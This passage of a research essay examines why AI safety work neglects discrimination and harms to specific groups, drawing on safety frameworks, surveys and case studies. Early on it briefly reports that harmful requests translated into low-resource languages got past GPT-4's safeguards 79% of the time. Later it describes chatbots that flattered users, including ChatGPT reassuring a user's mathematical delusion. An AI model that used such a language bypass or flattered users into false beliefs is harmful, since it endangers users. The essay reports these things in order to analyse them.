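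The gap also affects harms central to the narrow definition of safety. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages. The translated requests got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages. Newer models may do much better, but the experiment shows that weak coverage of a language such as Zulu can endanger people who don't speak it, because anyone with translation software can exploit the weakness.

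### What can stop a release?

Papers influence products only indirectly, whereas a frontier safety framework is a company's own plan for handling severe risks from its most advanced models. Under many of these frameworks, if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability, called a threshold, the company must add protections or hold the model back. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction.

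In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, which tests advanced models, compared twelve companies' safety frameworks as of December 2025. Eleven covered biological or chemical weapons, and most covered cyberattacks and some form of AI acting or improving itself without human control. Only two covered discrimination. The chipmaker NVIDIA listed "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere, which sells models to businesses, listed outputs that lead to illegal discrimination.

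Even the two exceptions, NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks, had neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting a release, though METR found each of these in nine of the frameworks. So none of the twelve companies had a capability threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA did require approval for its riskiest models from an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, reports these findings and adds that frameworks also put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and on sexual images made or shared without consent.

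A company may deal with discrimination outside its framework. Microsoft's framework, for instance, lets the company release lower-risk models under the rules of a separate Responsible AI Program. The frameworks are therefore a better guide to what a company has publicly said would make it stop than to everything it tests.

Companies also have a practical reason for leaving discrimination out. A capability threshold suits something that a model can't do today but might be able to do next year, such as guiding a novice through making a virus, whereas existing models already treat some people worse than others. A company could still limit how unequal the treatment is. For example, it could refuse to release a moderation system that wrongly blocks African American English more than 1.2 times as often as other English, or a chatbot whose medical advice is dangerous more than twice as often in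 Hausa as in English. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but so are many of the limits that companies set for weapons.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) shows that a broader approach can work. The institute is best known for warning about human extinction, but it grades AI companies on "current harms" as well as on their frameworks and their plans for existential safety.

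### Division of labour or neglect?

A defender of safety research can reply that it doesn't have to cover every harm if other researchers study the rest. Silva's figures give this reply some support. Over the six years there were almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers, and ethics kept a roughly steady share of a fast-growing total. Papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, or from about 0.24% to 0.34% of all accepted papers. The rapid growth of safety research evidently didn't stop other people from studying discrimination. At the machine-learning and language conferences, though, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% in 2025.

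The division of labour between safety and ethics research would fail if there were harms that neither field covered. The shortage of tests in African languages seems to be such a gap. Hausa speakers get less protection from bad advice, hate speech and help with weapons, and the split between the two fields can't explain why.

The division of work between the fields would also be failing if one field's discoveries didn't reach the other. Silva gives examples of safety measures that harm speakers of African American English. If the division were working well, researchers who later proposed similar measures would test them on that dialect. Safety abstracts almost never mention race, which suggests that researchers seldom run such tests, but someone would have to read the full papers to find out. Checking fifty post-2022 safety papers on filters or refusal training for any dialect test would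 take a few days.

The most serious failure in dividing work between safety and ethics would be if only safety findings could delay a product. Domino and Weedon argue that companies' lists of risks affect which harms the companies prioritise and which they defer. One of their examples is the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. US officials cited a possible way around the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic disputed the danger but suspended access in response to a government directive, and the government later lifted the restrictions. Domino and Weedon don't compare this with a case in which a company went ahead with a release after someone reported serious discrimination. Internal records of delayed and cancelled releases could show how often each kind of finding changed a decision, but companies rarely publish them.

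## Do the gaps come from who does the research?

Silva's counts show which topics safety researchers publish on, but not why they choose them. If the make-up of the workforce causes the gaps, people's backgrounds must affect how dangerous they think something is, those judgements must affect what they study, and what they study must affect the systems that reach the public. Researchers have investigated each step, though mostly outside AI safety. They have usually compared women with men, because few datasets record anything closer to exposure to harm.

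### Background and perceived risk

In surveys in the United States, white men tend to rate hazards as less dangerous than women and people from ethnic minorities do. Psychologists call this the white male effect. James Flynn and colleagues described it in 1994, and Melissa Finucane and colleagues studied it further in 2000. Researchers disagree about the cause. White men are also less exposed to many hazards, and if that explains the pattern, it would be good evidence for the argument.

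Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, reviews the rival explanations on the Cultural Cognition Project's website. Women might be biologically more inclined to worry about other people's welfare, but that wouldn't explain why minority men also worry more than white men. White men might worry less because they are politically less vulnerable, or because they are better educated and judge the risks more accurately. Kahan finds all of these explanations weak, because the effect comes only from white men who favour clear social ranks and think people should look after themselves.

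Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) argue in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* that people tend to dismiss a danger when taking it seriously would threaten an activity central to their identity. For example, a man who sees owning a gun as part of being a good father has a reason to doubt that guns are dangerous. They tested this idea on 1,800 people and found that worldview changed how race and gender related to perceived risk.

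If Kahan and colleagues are right, the white male effect may barely apply to AI safety workers. Almost none of the alignment researchers whom Berg and colleagues surveyed were conservative. Many of them chose their career because they think AI could be catastrophic, so they are hardly sceptical about risk in general. They might still play down particular harms that reflect badly on work they are proud of, but nobody seems to have tested this.

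The worldview explanation also fits attitudes to AI rather poorly. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reports that men saw less risk than women in driverless cars and AI medical diagnosis, as the white male effect would suggest. But it also reports that more conservative people saw more risk. Conservatism overlaps with the outlook Kahan describes, though the two aren't the same.

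*Racial Differences in Perceptions of Air Pollution Health Risk*, a study of the area around Houston, Texas, comes closer to testing exposure itself. Black and Hispanic residents saw a greater risk to their health from air pollution than white residents did. When the researchers accounted for exposure to pollution and for social and demographic differences, the gap between Hispanic and white residents was no longer significant, but the gap between Black and white residents remained highly significant. Black residents may have been responding to decades of pollution that current estimates miss, or may have trusted the authorities less. *Gendered Risk Perceptions Associated with Human-Wildlife Conflict* describes similar explanations for gender gaps, including differences in social roles, power and trust in institutions.

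The gender gap in perceived risk is common but usually small. In *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, a study of 2,169 people in Germany and Greece, women felt 0.24 standard deviations more threatened by radio-frequency fields than men did. At that difference, a randomly chosen woman has about a 57% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen man. If safety workers resembled these participants, raising the share of women on a team from 10% to 50% would increase the team's average worry by only a tenth of a standard deviation. But the average may be the wrong measure, since one worried person can be enough to get a test proposed.

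The gap is also modest for AI. Beatrice Magistro of Northeastern University and her colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023, as NDTV reports. They asked people to rate, from one to ten, whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. Women saw more risk than men both when AI was likely to complement their jobs and when it might automate them, according to Fortune (2026), so differences in job exposure can't fully explain the gap. Northeastern University (2026) adds that women were more sceptical than men about AI at work only when its economic effects were uncertain. Part of the gap may therefore reflect general attitudes to uncertainty.

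### Do AI researchers worry about different things?

Results for the public may not apply to people who build AI. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* found that women in the general population report using AI less and knowing less about it than men do, and either difference could make them more anxious. Neither is likely to be true of women who train AI models professionally.

Yet AI researchers' answers also differed by gender. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 8% of women and 4% of men mentioned bias when asked what one thing most worried them about AI. If half of the researchers had been women and these rates had stayed the same, about 6% would have mentioned bias, compared with the actual 4.5%. That is a noticeable increase, but 92% of the women didn't mention bias either.

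Beliefs about the technology made a similar difference. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) was inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Only 3.4% of all answers concerned existential risk. A company could recruit more women and still have a team whose members all expect the same future and worry about the same things.

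One might expect researchers and the public to disagree most when researchers have something to gain. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without the copyright holders' consent. Support was 31% among practitioners and 4% among the public. Loakman and Lin suggest a possible conflict of interest, because easier access to data could help practitioners' careers.

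But they recruited people through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange website, so either group could be unrepresentative. O'Donovan and colleagues found much less disagreement on a similar question. In their survey, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers said companies should need explicit permission from creators, compared with 37% of the British public in an earlier survey. A quarter of the public answered "don't know", but only 5% of the researchers did. Among people who gave an opinion, about half of the public and nearly half of the researchers wanted explicit permission.

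The two groups did differ widely in how they saw AI's benefits, and researchers were less concerned than the public about whether AI systems explain their decisions. Employers also seemed to matter. Researchers at companies were more likely than other researchers to say that the public worries too much about AI, and almost none named the environment as their main worry. People who share a nationality, a gender and a degree may therefore still see risks differently because of where they work. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities, and the survey didn't single out safety workers, so it is only indirect evidence about the people who design safeguards.

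### From worries to research topics

Women and men could worry about somewhat different things and still study the same ones. The closest evidence from AI safety comes from 719 applicants to the MATS fellowship for summer 2024 or winter 2024–25 who gave their gender. Interest skewed most towards men in interpretability and most towards women in AI governance. Women were also relatively more interested in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together.

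MATS staff suggested that the applicants' education might explain this, since most people in physics and software engineering are men and most in the humanities are women. If so, recruiting women with physics degrees would do little to change the topics, while recruiting men from the humanities might do more. Applicants' interests also don't show what they went on to research, because mentors largely decide that.

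If interests carried over into publications, a more balanced workforce would probably produce a smaller share of interpretability papers. That would close only a little of the gap Silva found, because interpretability accounts for 35% of the safety papers she examined and the rest also seldom mention harm to particular people.

The best evidence that researchers' identities affect what they study comes from medicine. In *Who do we invent for?*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) used software to analyse the text of US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. It classified 441,504 patents as focused on women, focused on men or neutral (Koning, The Conversation). Patents by all-female teams were 35% more likely than those by all-male teams to focus on women's health. The pattern held across decades and research areas, so it wasn't just a result of women working in gynaecology.

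The 35% is a relative difference. If 10 in every 100 patents by all-male teams had concerned women's health, the figure for all-female teams would have been 13 or 14. *Fewer women receiving biomedical patents means fewer inventions to treat women* (2021) reports that mixed teams made up mostly of women were only 18% more likely to hold patents that would help women. It also gives the researchers' estimate that about 6,500 inventions are missing because so few inventors were women.

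That estimate assumes that the inventors' gender caused the difference. Koning and colleagues couldn't randomly assign women to laboratories, and a drug company might have put its female scientists on menopause projects regardless of their preferences. In an earlier version of the study, *Female Inventors and Inventions* (2019), the effect was stronger when the lead inventor was a woman. This makes personal choice a more plausible explanation, because lead inventors usually have more control over the topic. It also suggests that who supervises AI safety research matters more than who joins it, and men make up a larger share of the supervisors.

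McGill University's *Patently harmful* also reports that female inventors were more likely to test whether an invention affected men and women differently, for instance whether a drug had worse side effects in women. This result is closer to the work of an AI safety team, where the equivalent would be checking a hate-speech filter's error rates by dialect.

Still, women's health fits the argument unusually well, because gender predicts almost perfectly who might develop a condition such as endometriosis. The link between identity and topic is probably weaker for most AI harms.

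### Does the programmer's background show in the product?

Only one large experiment has compared engineers' backgrounds with another cause of biased systems. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's mathematics scores from the kind of information on a job application. Each engineer then applied the program to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions. To look for discrimination, the researchers also had the programs assess pairs of applicants identical except for gender.

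About four-fifths of the engineers were attending a university machine-learning course, and the rest were freelancers. (The published summary gives the number of freelancers as 60 and also as 20% of the total, but 60 out of 400 is 15%.) The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

- One group received biased training data, from which some people were missing in a non-random way.
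- Another received data without this problem.
- A third received the biased data and a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last received the biased data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for missing people.

Training data was the main source of biased predictions. Engineers who received better data also worked longer and responded more to incentives, which accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

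Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs. Engineers who scored lower on a psychological test of implicit bias about gender and careers did no better. This counts against the simple claim that a female engineer will produce a fairer system, but it is weak evidence about race because only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, roughly 20 people, or five in each group. The study could also have missed a modest difference.

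Exposure to a harm should help most when people decide which harms to look for, but the experiment left out that stage by giving everyone the same assignment. The fault in the data was also statistical. Certain people were missing from the spreadsheet, and being a woman doesn't help an engineer notice that.

"Biased data" and "biased programmers" aren't entirely separate causes, because in a company someone has to choose the data, pay for it and judge whether it is good enough. A team that includes a speaker of African American English might question the labels before anyone trains a filter on them. Cowgill and colleagues' experiment shows how much it can help to have better data, but it can't show who would have asked for that data, because the researchers decided who got which data.

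Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions gave more accurate results than averaging two men's, because two men's errors were more likely to be similar. Page's theorem describes this effect, in which different mistakes partly cancel out. The women's programs were no more accurate than the men's, and nothing suggests that the women knew about harms the men had missed. Companies may therefore benefit from combining independently built models, which they could do with or without a diverse team.

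### Money, method and access

The gaps may come from cost as well as from who does the research. Studying people costs far more than studying models. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (*Studying People to Study AI*, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee said that a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another planned a $300,000 neuroscience study of people using AI but dropped it after losing a grant. These are only two examples and may be extreme, but a researcher with a small budget has an obvious reason to run an automated benchmark instead of studying people.

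Survey respondents rated how much various barriers had affected their research with human participants, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time had the highest average rating, at 2.6. The table compares technical and sociotechnical researchers.

| Barrier | Technical | Sociotechnical | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
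| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| Ethics approval | 1.6 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Effect on publication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

Technical and sociotechnical researchers were about equally short of money and participants, yet sociotechnical researchers did much more research with people. Scarcity can explain why the whole field does less of it than its members would like, but not why technical researchers do less than their colleagues. Unfamiliarity with the methods better explains that difference. This unfamiliarity comes from a researcher's academic discipline, so a technical researcher who had grown up poor or outside Europe and North America might be just as unsure how to run an interview study.

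But technical researchers also valued studies of people. For serious harms already occurring, they rated such studies 0.42 points more useful than automated or theoretical methods, compared with 0.74 points among sociotechnical researchers. Both preferences were weaker for future harms. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from a multidisciplinary conference on safe and ethical AI, so technical researchers elsewhere may be less sympathetic to studies of people.

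Their interviews also show how researchers' demographics and methods can interact. A woman in a theoretical research group said she avoided studies with human participants because "people will think I am just here because I'm a woman". Adding women to a team may not change its topics if they have to avoid certain topics to be taken seriously. Another interviewee was a doctoral student whose adviser cared mainly about benchmark scores, so the student was trying to fit their own questions into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. In such a case, the adviser's priorities explain more about the published topic than the student's background does.

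Limited access to data is another obstacle for researchers of every background. Companies hold most of the records of how people use their chatbots, and an outside researcher can't learn how often Hausa speakers receive dangerous medical advice if no company will share the conversations. Ethics researchers face the same obstacle, but Silva found that their papers used evidence from deployed systems six times as often as safety papers did, so some evidence is evidently available to people who look for it.

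Publication venues explain less of the gaps than one might expect. Of Silva's ethics papers, 65.8% appeared at machine-learning and language conferences, so reviewers there accept research on harm to people. Venue matters more for papers on race. The language conferences published 85 papers focused on race, about 0.6% of their total and ten times the rate at the machine-learning conferences. Bias shows up readily in text, which may explain this difference more than who attends each kind of conference.

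Catastrophic risk is a useful test of whether the gaps come from who does the research. Safety workers are about as exposed to a global catastrophe as anyone else, and many of them joined the field to prevent one. If researchers simply studied what they feared for themselves, papers on these dangers should be common. Yet topics such as scheming AI systems and biological weapons make up only 1.3% of the safety papers, while interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72%. Most of the published work is about things that a researcher can measure on a model with a computer.

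A defender of the demographic explanation could reply that general methods are meant to prevent catastrophes, so research on catastrophes is common under other names. This reply has some merit, because someone who studies a model's internal workings may well hope to detect deception, and few researchers would look there for evidence about benefit claimants. If so, researchers would study both kinds of harm less because models are easier to measure, but their own concerns would still affect which general methods they developed. Silva's counts can't separate these influences, partly because she didn't record who wrote the papers.

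### An experiment that could separate the causes

To separate the effect of the people from the effect of their resources, a study would have to vary the two independently. Researchers could recruit engineers of similar ability, some of whom had depended on a particular kind of system, such as software that decides benefit claims. They would form teams of three and randomly decide which teams included someone with that experience. Every team would then receive the same benefits chatbot and one month to find and fix its faults.

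The organisers would also randomly choose half of the teams of each kind to receive a set of anonymised user conversations and extra money for interviews. All the teams would choose their own tests. Beforehand, benefits lawyers and claimants would list the chatbot's serious faults, including some that affect nearly every user and some that affect only claimants in unusual situations. The main result would be how many faults of each type each team fixed.

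If exposure matters, teams with a former claimant should fix more of the claimant-specific faults even without the extra resources, but have little advantage on other faults. If money and data matter more, both kinds of team should improve by about the same amount when they receive the extra resources. Former claimants may also propose good tests that their teammates vote down. To detect this, the organisers would need to record the tests each person proposed as well as those the team ran.

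The experiment would need about 175 teams with a former claimant and 175 without, or 1,050 engineers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. That is nearly as many people as McAleese counted in the field of AI safety, so most participants would have to come from elsewhere. Former claimants would also differ from their teammates in ways other than exposure. Giving some of the teams without a claimant a written account of claimants' experiences would help show whether claimants' knowledge can be passed on.

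A fellowship could run a smaller test of the funding explanation. It could invite all its fellows to propose a study involving people affected by AI, then fund some of the acceptable proposals by lottery. A year later, it could compare what the winners and losers published. If most of the winners completed their studies and most of the losers returned to working on benchmarks, the obstacle was money, at least for people who already wanted to do the work. If hardly any fellows submitted a proposal, the fellowship would have reason to examine whom it admits and what their mentors encourage them to study.

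## Who first raised the harms that safeguards now address?

Nobody has run an experiment like that, but the histories of particular harms give some evidence. If the knowledge version of the argument is right, the people who suffered a harm should often have noticed it before the company did. If staff already knew and the company did nothing, the problem was a lack of authority or will, and a team with different members but the same powers might have done no better.

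### Face analysis

Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, kept encountering software that couldn't detect her face. As an undergraduate, she had to get a robot to play peek-a-boo, but it couldn't detect her. In *How I'm fighting bias in algorithms*, she recalls that she used her roommate's face to finish the assignment and assumed that "somebody else will solve this problem". Later, on a tour of a start-up in Hong Kong, a robot detected everyone except her, and she learned that its developers had used the same free software. As a graduate student at MIT, she built a mirror that projected digital masks onto her reflection, but she could hardly test it unless she wore a white mask. She made the problem the subject of her master's thesis in 2016, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a page by the Algorithmic Justice League, which she founded.

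In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses whether a face is male or female. The usual test photographs would have hidden poor accuracy on dark skin. In one US government set, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so a program could get a third of them wrong and lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. Across the three programs, the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

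Other researchers had found errors of this kind before Buolamwini did. She and Gebru cite a 2012 study in which face recognition systems used by US police were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. Those systems match a face to a name, while the programs she and Gebru tested in 2018 guessed a person's gender. The software that failed Buolamwini only had to detect a face. That experience gave her reason to suspect other face analysis systems, but she needed a new set of photographs to learn how bad the errors were.

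It is unclear what the companies knew. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper came out, so at least one person inside an audited company knew about the errors before the public did. There is no public record of anyone warning the product teams earlier.

The companies reduced the errors quickly once the researchers had measured them. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results on 19 December 2017. IBM released a new version 66 days later, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies.

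| Company | Gap between best- and worst-served groups, 2017 | Gap in 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points | – |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | – |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points | – |
| Amazon | not tested | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | – | 22.5% |

Amazon and Kairos could have read about the problem in the newspapers. Their high error rates suggest that the other three companies improved more because they were publicly named than because they learned of the problem. But nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's error rates in 2017, so those two companies may have been improving too.

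*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, traces many later audits to this study. The gains seem to have lasted. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reports much higher accuracy than in 2018 on the darker-skinned women in the same photographs. But on a second set of photographs, accuracy was still lowest for African-American women.

This case supports the knowledge version better than any other here. A dark-skinned engineer at any of these companies might have found the fault by sitting in front of a webcam. But Buolamwini had known about it for years before she did anything, and by then she had training, time and a place at MIT, while most people the software failed had none of these.

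### A fault that police chiefs knew about

British police run about 25,000 searches a month comparing a picture of an unknown person with some 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the government commissioned independent tests of this system in winter 2023, partly to understand its biases. The testers did not need anyone's personal experience, because checking accuracy by race, age and gender was routine by then.

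In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. Wilding and Boffey report this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on police documents obtained by journalists. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the confidence threshold, the score a photograph needs before the system suggests it as a match. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced any potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing investigative leads, and the council reversed its decision the month after making it.

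The Home Office published the test results in December 2025. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the rates of false identification as 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Even the data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the results until the week before. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular contact.

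The Home Office replies that trained officers check every suggested match, and that it has bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match, and those questioned may never learn that a computer match led police to them. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States in recent years.

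A Black police chief involved in the decision might have argued for keeping the higher threshold, but she would have told her colleagues nothing new. The incentive version of the argument fits this case much better. Police forces could see the leads they were losing and complained at once, while the people the system wrongly picked out couldn't complain because they didn't know it was happening.

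Essex Police, by contrast, paused its use of a different system, live facial recognition cameras mounted on vans, after a study by Cambridge academics, as reported in Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The academics had 188 actors walk past the cameras and found that false identifications were extremely rare, but that the system was better at recognising Black participants than others. Someone with Buolamwini's experience would have expected the opposite error, so even a person with high exposure would have needed the measurements.

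### Chatbots and vulnerable users

Bereaved parents did the most to bring the dangers of chatbots to public attention. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, eight months after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died that April. After the deaths, the parents could read their sons' conversations with the chatbots, which almost nobody else had seen. The Raines allege that ChatGPT drew Adam away from his family and gave him information about suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

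Some adults have described being drawn into delusions. In August 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, had spent three weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him. He realised it wasn't after consulting a different chatbot. Brooks was directly exposed to the harm, but he could report it only afterwards because part of the harm was being unable to recognise it.

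Safety researchers had studied a likely cause well before either family sued. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, showed that leading chatbots tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. It traced this partly to training on human ratings, because people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. In August 2024, OpenAI listed emotional reliance as a risk in its safety report on GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine later used. So people with no special exposure to the harm had identified a likely cause and one form of the danger. The parents added evidence of how badly it could end for a child and gave the company a reason to act faster.

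OpenAI has also described overruling its own testers. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because automated tests looked good and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests that could hold back a release specifically measured sycophancy.

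Adam Raine died two weeks before that update, so it can't have contributed to his death, but it does show how the company weighed a warning. The testers had a vague impression that something was wrong, and the company had data that suggested otherwise. Some of that data was approving ratings from users, the people most exposed to the harm, and asking them what they wanted helped cause the problem.

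OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, about five weeks after the Raines sued. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards, in August 2026. The article also mentions dozens of private suits, a suit by Florida in June and another by British Columbia in September.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states also sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and would keep improving them. It has reason to take such suits seriously, since in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that included claims by nearly every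 state about children's safety on its platforms.

According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states also accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose risks it knew about. If the states obtain internal documents through the lawsuits, those documents may show who warned whom, and when. Some of the states' demands go beyond harm to users. They would restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, a central concern of AI safety in the narrow sense.

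### Sexualised fake images

In December 2017 the journalist Samantha Cole reported that a Reddit user was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos with machine-learning software, so the technique was public knowledge almost from the start. In April 2018 a fake pornographic video of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, spread across India. She wrote later that year that it had made her far more cautious about what she posted. Targets such as Ayyub could explain harms that outsiders might underrate, for example that a video can still drive a woman out of public debate when everyone knows it is fake.

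"Nudification" apps exist to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Their owners don't need a woman on the team to point out the harm, so ignorance can't explain why it continued.

For a general image generator, the harm is a misuse that the company could try to prevent. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in early 2026 users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, created thousands of nude images of people, including minors, which caused an international outcry. xAI had had public notice since August 2025, when a reporter for *The Verge* chose the "spicy" setting on its video tool and received topless videos of Taylor Swift. By Olson's count, the company had two or three full-time safety staff in March 2026, too few to do much about any harm, regardless of who they were.

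The Digital Services Act could apply to Grok because Grok was built into a large social network, but it could not apply to a stand-alone app, as Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains. Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament who steered the new law, told Euronews (2026) that legislators saw a revision of the AI Act as a chance to close this gap. They reached a provisional deal in May. The deal also covers companies that sell AI systems without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The makers of general image generators therefore have to look for this misuse before release, whether or not anyone on their staff fears it.

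The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, nine years after Cole's article and less than a year after the outcry over Grok. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. This gives targets a power they lacked before, but only after the image exists.

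NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) describes research that found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still online in the EU on the first day of the ban. The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes herself, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". According to 81 of her fellow members, Austria was one of three countries that still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban.

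### A harm that patients could not see

The victims of one well-documented harm had almost no chance of noticing it. Many US hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as more attention from nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically considered for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

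The algorithm's designers wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but they trained it to predict each patient's costs, without using race. Hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm predicted these costs accurately and therefore underrated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

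A patient whom the algorithm passed over would never hear from the programme. The researchers could find the pattern because they had the scores, medical records and costs together.

An engineer whose relatives had put off treatment because they couldn't pay or didn't trust the hospital might still have objected earlier, when a colleague proposed using cost as a measure of need. But a health economist might have objected too, since unequal spending on care was well known.

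The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on an experimental version that predicted health as well as cost. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and this version reduced that gap by 84%. No public document indicates that the manufacturer's staff knew about the bias before the researchers' analysis.

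### Not knowing and not acting

A company can fail to prevent a harm because nobody there knows about it, or because those who know can't or won't act. Most of these cases involved some of each.

| Case | Who raised it | What others already knew | Time before a safeguard | What seems to have forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | A researcher whose face the software missed | A 2012 study had found similar errors | About six years after that study | Public naming of the companies |
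| UK police searches | Testers hired by the government | Home Office tests in 2022 had shown differences | Over three years to choose a replacement | Official tests, then publicity |
| Chatbots | Bereaved parents, users who had delusions | OpenAI had listed emotional reliance as a risk | 13 months to parental controls | Lawsuits and press coverage |
| Sexualised images | Targets and journalists | The makers of nudification apps knew | Nine years to the EU ban | The outcry over Grok |
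| Health-care algorithm | Researchers with patient data | Unequal spending on care was well known | Unknown | The researchers' results |

Affected people led in three of the five cases, but they weren't strictly the first to know, because someone had already published a related error, named the risk or reported the technique. Affected people added detail about how the harm worked in practice and kept pressing the issue after others had moved on. This supports the incentive version of the argument more than the knowledge version. It also suggests that written warnings have little effect until someone has a reason to pursue them.

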